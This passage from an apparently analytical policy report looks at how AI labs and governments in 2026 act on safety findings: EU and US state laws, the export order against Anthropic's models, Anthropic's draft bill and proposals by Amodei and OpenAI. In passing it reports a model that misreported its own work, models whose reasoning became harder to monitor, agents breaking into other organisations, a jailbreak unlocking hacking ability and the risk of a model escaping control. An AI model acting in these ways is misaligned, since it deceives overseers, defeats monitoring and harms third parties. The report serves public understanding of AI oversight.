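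The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 thought that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. The AI Daily Brief reports that they also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI development.

The letter had support from lab leaders as well as staff. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. It asked the American government to support an international framework, so a lab could endorse it without changing its own plans. The signatures are still good evidence that many people at competing labs would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, which is an assumption of the first game. They are also evidence of how little power those people have, since Zuckerberg publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown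 two months after Meta's chief scientist signed.

### Which findings move labs

Labs have reacted most strongly when harm had already happened and was clearly their fault. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training in response to the break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations, though neither company's framework had a rule for that situation. Findings about long-run risk have had less effect. The index's reviewers found that labs lacked a plan for controlling superhuman systems, but no lab has paused until it had one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model's written reasoning had become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour.

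The competition argument helps explain the difference. A lab that stops its own agents from attacking other companies nearly eliminates its risk of being responsible for the next attack. But if five labs contribute equally to the risk that someone loses control of a powerful system, a lab that removes its own share lowers the total by only a fifth and bears the whole burden of doing so. Long-run findings are also easier to dispute. Nobody at OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack was unlikely, but reasonable people disagree about where a twofold speed-up at Anthropic will lead.

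A lab may treat harm that is about to happen much like harm that has already happened. Mythos had not harmed the public when Anthropic held it back, but it had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Attackers could have used it within days of a release, and everyone would have known it was Anthropic's model. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were less dangerous, but customers would soon have noticed that it misreported its own work.

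Anthropic's delay to pretraining is a more serious exception because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it and fear of theft was only part of the reason. The 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor addresses a long-run risk even more directly. Both measures are short, and they suggest that labs will act on distant dangers as long as the delay is brief enough for a lab that is only a few months ahead.

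Some immediate harms have not slowed the labs down. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and other companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged people who later died by suicide to harm themselves. No lab is known to have paused training a frontier model because of these lawsuits. The companies dispute some of the claims, and they can change how a chatbot responds to distressed users without delaying the next model. The break-ins affected training more, partly because the fault was in the training itself.

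## Can law make review findings binding?

Labs have mostly decided for themselves which review findings to act on. A law can narrow that choice by making a lab disclose a finding, undergo an audit, pay a fine, or stop a release or a training run. As of December 2026, most laws written for frontier labs rely on disclosure and fines. The clearest case of a government taking a frontier model off the market came under a US export law.

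| Rule | What it can do after a bad finding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demand information, test the model, require changes, impose fines, or have the model restricted or withdrawn | European Commission's powers over general-purpose models in force since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Fine a lab up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fine a lab up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
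| Illinois's SB 315 | Require an annual audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| US export controls | Cut off a model's foreign users, including the lab's own foreign staff | Used against Anthropic from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Nothing enforceable | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that every frontier model exceeds. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

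The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties in stages. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. A panel of scientists can prompt this by sending the Commission a formal alert. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. Among the laws in force, this power comes closest to making a finding about a particular model binding on the lab that developed it.

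The main gap is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can't use it to stop the pretraining of a model that nobody in Europe can buy yet. A lab that used a model only for its own research could probably avoid most of the duties too.

The Commission's July 2025 code of practice partly fills the gap. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a lab a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories to the safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. They also promise to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The lab still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must send the Commission its framework and a report on each model, so a regulator can at least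 question the reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

### The American states

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries cover the stage that outsiders know least about, but they aren't public.

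SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal one. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can also write a framework for the state that is separate from its own safety policy. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic produced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a review found that Anthropic had broken the Responsible Scaling Policy, California would probably have a case only if the same conduct also broke the Frontier Compliance Framework or made one of the company's public statements about risk false.

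In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misbehaviour that its framework required. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore depends largely on the wording of a framework that OpenAI wrote itself.

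Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine. A $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU could fine the same lab up to $1.5 billion.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further than California's law by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. A review that found a severe risk could therefore have made a release illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the amended law, a developer's main obligation after a review is to disclose it.

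Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, which could fill a gap that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California also passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Rules for auditors can make their findings more trustworthy, but someone still needs the power to act on them. If auditors check only whether a lab followed its own framework, a lab with a weak framework can pass. The Illinois audits also start late. If Anthropic keeps developing models at twice its old rate, it will make more progress before the first audit than it would have made in two years at the old rate.

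None of these European or American state laws appears to have led to a public fine or order against a frontier lab. That is weak evidence about how well they work, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months and two of the state laws have not fully taken effect. The lawsuit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI is the closest thing to a legal attempt to stop training.

### How the United States stopped Claude Fable 5

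On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not identify and block foreign users alone at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

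The government never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce often sends such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips to China. Each letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Earlier letters concerned specific customers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world.

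Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for these controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

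Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think Commerce doesn't have that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, which probably made a ruling less likely, because courts are reluctant to decide disputes that have ended.

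### Was there a safety review behind the order?

It's doubtful that a safety review produced the finding. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, says an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method could give users the underlying model's full hacking ability, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. CNN identified the company as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had a commercial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

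Anthropic considered the finding minor. In a statement carried by MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that applying the same standard to every lab would halt nearly all new releases. The UK AI Security Institute's results support this, since by December 2025 its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tried. But the same jailbreak is more dangerous in a model that is better at hacking, which is why Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview from general sale.

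The more careful review came after the order. Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model. Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Neither Commerce nor Anthropic explained what Anthropic had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the review made the model safer or persuaded officials that the first finding had been exaggerated.

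Politics may also have influenced the decision. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government was singling the company out. Nobody has shown that this happened, but secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel.

### What the order slowed

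The order took both models away from customers for 18 days. It didn't forbid training, but it also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using Mythos 5 for two weeks. An order under the EU's Act would normally affect only customers.

Anthropic would be better prepared for a second order like this one. If it had been able to check its customers' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, and the order would have stopped much less. A lab that builds such a check can comply with an export order and still sell a dangerous model to most of its home market. Export law is a poor long-term tool for blocking unsafe releases because a jailbreak works as well for American criminals as for foreign ones.

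Before the order, Italy's data protection authority had forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in 2023, but its complaint concerned privacy.

### The restriction on GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month without receiving a comparable order. It showed the government the model's capabilities before launch, and the government asked it to start with a small group of vetted partners, which OpenAI announced on 26 June that it would do. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step while it helped the government develop a repeatable process for future releases under a 2 June executive order, which set up voluntary cooperation between the labs and the government.

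The restriction delayed the full public launch, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it was deciding two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's best models, so its choice was less free than the word "voluntary" suggests. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't want the government "picking the customers". The distinction is useful because testing a model can give the government reasons to delay it, while choosing the customers also lets the government decide which companies benefit first.

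### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding of the labs than the June order was. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company would not break the law by ignoring an auditor's finding.

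The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company falsely told investors or customers that it was following the accord, they might be able to sue. The risk is greatest for companies with publicly traded shares, which now include Anthropic.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported. The appointment gave the government someone to deal with the labs but did not give the accord any legal force. Later that month Anthropic brought METR's staff into its offices. This fits the accord's call for outside scrutiny, but Amodei had promised it more than two weeks before the signing. OpenAI had also made its promise by then. The accord may make it harder for companies to back out of such promises, but it probably wasn't why either company made one.

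### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had asked for stronger rules in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a legal power to block dangerous releases, with fines that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Each developer would have to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The rules would cover only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

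In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each lab regularly and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. This would be a big improvement on current practice, because a lab couldn't delay or redact the warning. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, was published without most of its best evidence.

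Commerce's power to act on such a warning would be narrow. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the judge could do so only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and severe enough to kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out harms such as fraud.

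The bill also omits AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic's June proposal had listed as a catastrophic risk. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed therefore could not have led to a halt unless someone also showed that the speedup made one of the three listed disasters imminent. That would be very hard to show, because faster progress usually raises the risk from later models more than from the current one.

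The reported threshold also specifies how large the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths, a thousand times the bill's minimum, but a judge could still decide that a 5% chance isn't an imminent risk.

Anthropic's draft would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. It would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. These are the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Labs could pay their auditors directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but a lab that disliked a result might still be able to hire a different auditor next time.

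Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June order supports his argument, because Commerce shut down Fable 5 with a letter, and under the bill it would probably have had to go to a judge with evidence of a much larger danger.

### Should the power to stop a model be broad?

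Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group. He thinks the FRONTIER Act gives the government much more power to write detailed rules and stronger powers for an emergency shutdown. He prefers parts of Anthropic's draft, including its rules on what auditors may see and its requirement that they work with a lab continuously. He also offers the best defence of the draft's weaker powers, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse broad ones.

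After June, Anthropic had good reason to worry about that. But Mowshowitz thinks the company was protecting itself from the government at the expense of rules for everyone. A law could reduce both dangers by letting an agency halt a model in an emergency for a few days, after which the halt would end unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could act within hours, as they did in June, but would soon have to justify the halt to a judge.

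Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws so that states clearly kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He also said that any federal law that overrides state rules should be generally stronger than what the states can do. Mowshowitz replied that the draft did not meet that test.

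### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed much more in his November essay. The table compares his proposals with Anthropic's draft and with a statement that OpenAI's leaders published hours later.

| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's essay | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a lab | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A regulator | Not specified |
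| What they could stop | Release or use | Release, training or internal use | Progress past an agreed level of capability |
| Grounds | An imminent, very large harm of three kinds | Unacceptable risk, or capability that has outgrown safety | Safeguards that don't match the model's capability |
| Wait before a model helps build its successor | None | 60 to 90 days at first | None |
| State laws | Overrides some | States can be stricter | Not mentioned |

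Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles. Under the first, a lab would assess its alignment, monitoring and security whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The third, modeled on bank supervision, would require every frontier lab to give evaluators access close to an employee's.

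The fourth principle is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, as a first version of this rule.

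As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the time lost would grow with the new model's usefulness for research. If the new model made researchers twice as fast as the old one did, a 60- to 90-day wait would set the lab back by 30 to 45 days. If it made them only 10% faster, the lab would lose five to eight days. A lab that trained two models a year, each doubling its speed, could lose two to three months a year, more than Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining.

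A wait of this length would also give reviewers time to finish. METR spent 78 days assessing Anthropic and published its assessment a week later, so a 90-day wait would have been just long enough, but a 60-day wait would not. The wait would not by itself make a finding binding, but a finding could give the agency a reason to extend it. Of all the proposals, this one most directly connects a review to the rate of capability gain.

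The fifth principle would let an agency block the training or release of models above set capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but doesn't specify the levels. He considers the US government's AI testing centre a suitable agency to set them.

Amodei also says that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued, and that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. The second point contradicts the draft bill Anthropic had circulated. Bullock wrote on X that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its essays say. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, and a revised bill would show whether it has.

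### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would set an evolving limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, because even a well-aligned system could be beyond control if nobody understood it. The second would require a lab to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new level of capability.

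OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, if it gives three words probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

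Unlike ordinary tests, perplexity doesn't run out of hard questions. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is difficult to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. It also depends on the text, since any model will predict a legal contract better than a poem. Recent gains have increasingly come from reinforcement learning, and a limit based only on perplexity would miss much of that progress. OpenAI accepts that labs would need other evaluations too.

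OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on monitorability. This is a demanding choice, because the company's own tests found that the written reasoning of its last two flagship models had become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. If labs had agreed on such a threshold in the summer, and set it at GPT-5.6 Sol's level, OpenAI might not have been able to release GPT-6 Astra. But the statement sets no level and provides no way to enforce one, and a finding would bind only the labs that had agreed to it. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

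### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating frontier labs lets incumbents write the rules and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker reports that he also says Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. The June order is good evidence for his second point, since officials gave Anthropic few details of their concern and never published the order.

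His first point is weaker. Anthropic's proposed spending and revenue thresholds would exempt companies like Argil, and the 60- to 90-day wait would most burden the labs with the strongest models. Companies trying to catch up could also benefit if the leaders had to wait. But licensing, audit and security rules are easier to meet for a company that already has hundreds of people doing this work, so they would be harder for a new frontier lab than for Anthropic or OpenAI.

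David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that hold back its rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He thinks companies that capture their regulators usually do it slowly and in private, whereas politicians are debating AI in public. The draft bill only partly fits his argument. The public saw it only because it leaked, but it then drew so much criticism within days that Anthropic promised to change it.

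### Can anyone check compliance?

The 60- to 90-day wait would be hard to enforce from outside, because a lab could use a new model to help develop the next one without outsiders knowing. An embedded evaluator could check the logs, but would also have to judge which tasks counted as safety work.

A lab could also avoid the wait by training models in small steps. Suppose the rule applied to a model that scored at least ten points higher than the last one. A lab could train three models, each six points better than the one before, and gain 18 points without waiting. The agency could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through the wait.

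Companies could also game the reporting rules, as Mowshowitz warns, and testing has the same weakness if a bad result has no consequences. The power to block training would help, but an agency would need staff who understood the models well enough to use that power, and a lab can pay those people much more than a government can.

### Do the rules reach China?

Freedom Bunker mocks the idea that China would slow down because Congress passed a speed limit. American law wouldn't apply to Chinese labs, and Chinese models might catch up while American ones waited. Amodei says American labs are sometimes six to 12 months ahead. If the wait delayed each new American model by 30 to 45 days, Chinese labs kept their current pace and nothing else changed, a nine-month lead would last for six to nine models, or at least three years at two models a year.

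Amodei's answer is to slow China down through tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and limits on its use of foreign data centres. New American rules on remote access to chips have already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia, according to Diario TI. These measures would preserve more of the lead but also give China less reason to agree to a joint slowdown.

Laws elsewhere do reach Chinese companies to some extent. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a frontier model in Europe, even if the model's weights are free to download. China also requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, so its officials can stop a release. Those assessments have mostly concerned politically sensitive and harmful content, but the government could extend them to catastrophic risks.

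The argument about China is also a weaker objection to a rule for American labs than to a pause by one of them. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next pretraining run. A federal rule would make both companies wait, so neither would fall behind the other by obeying it.
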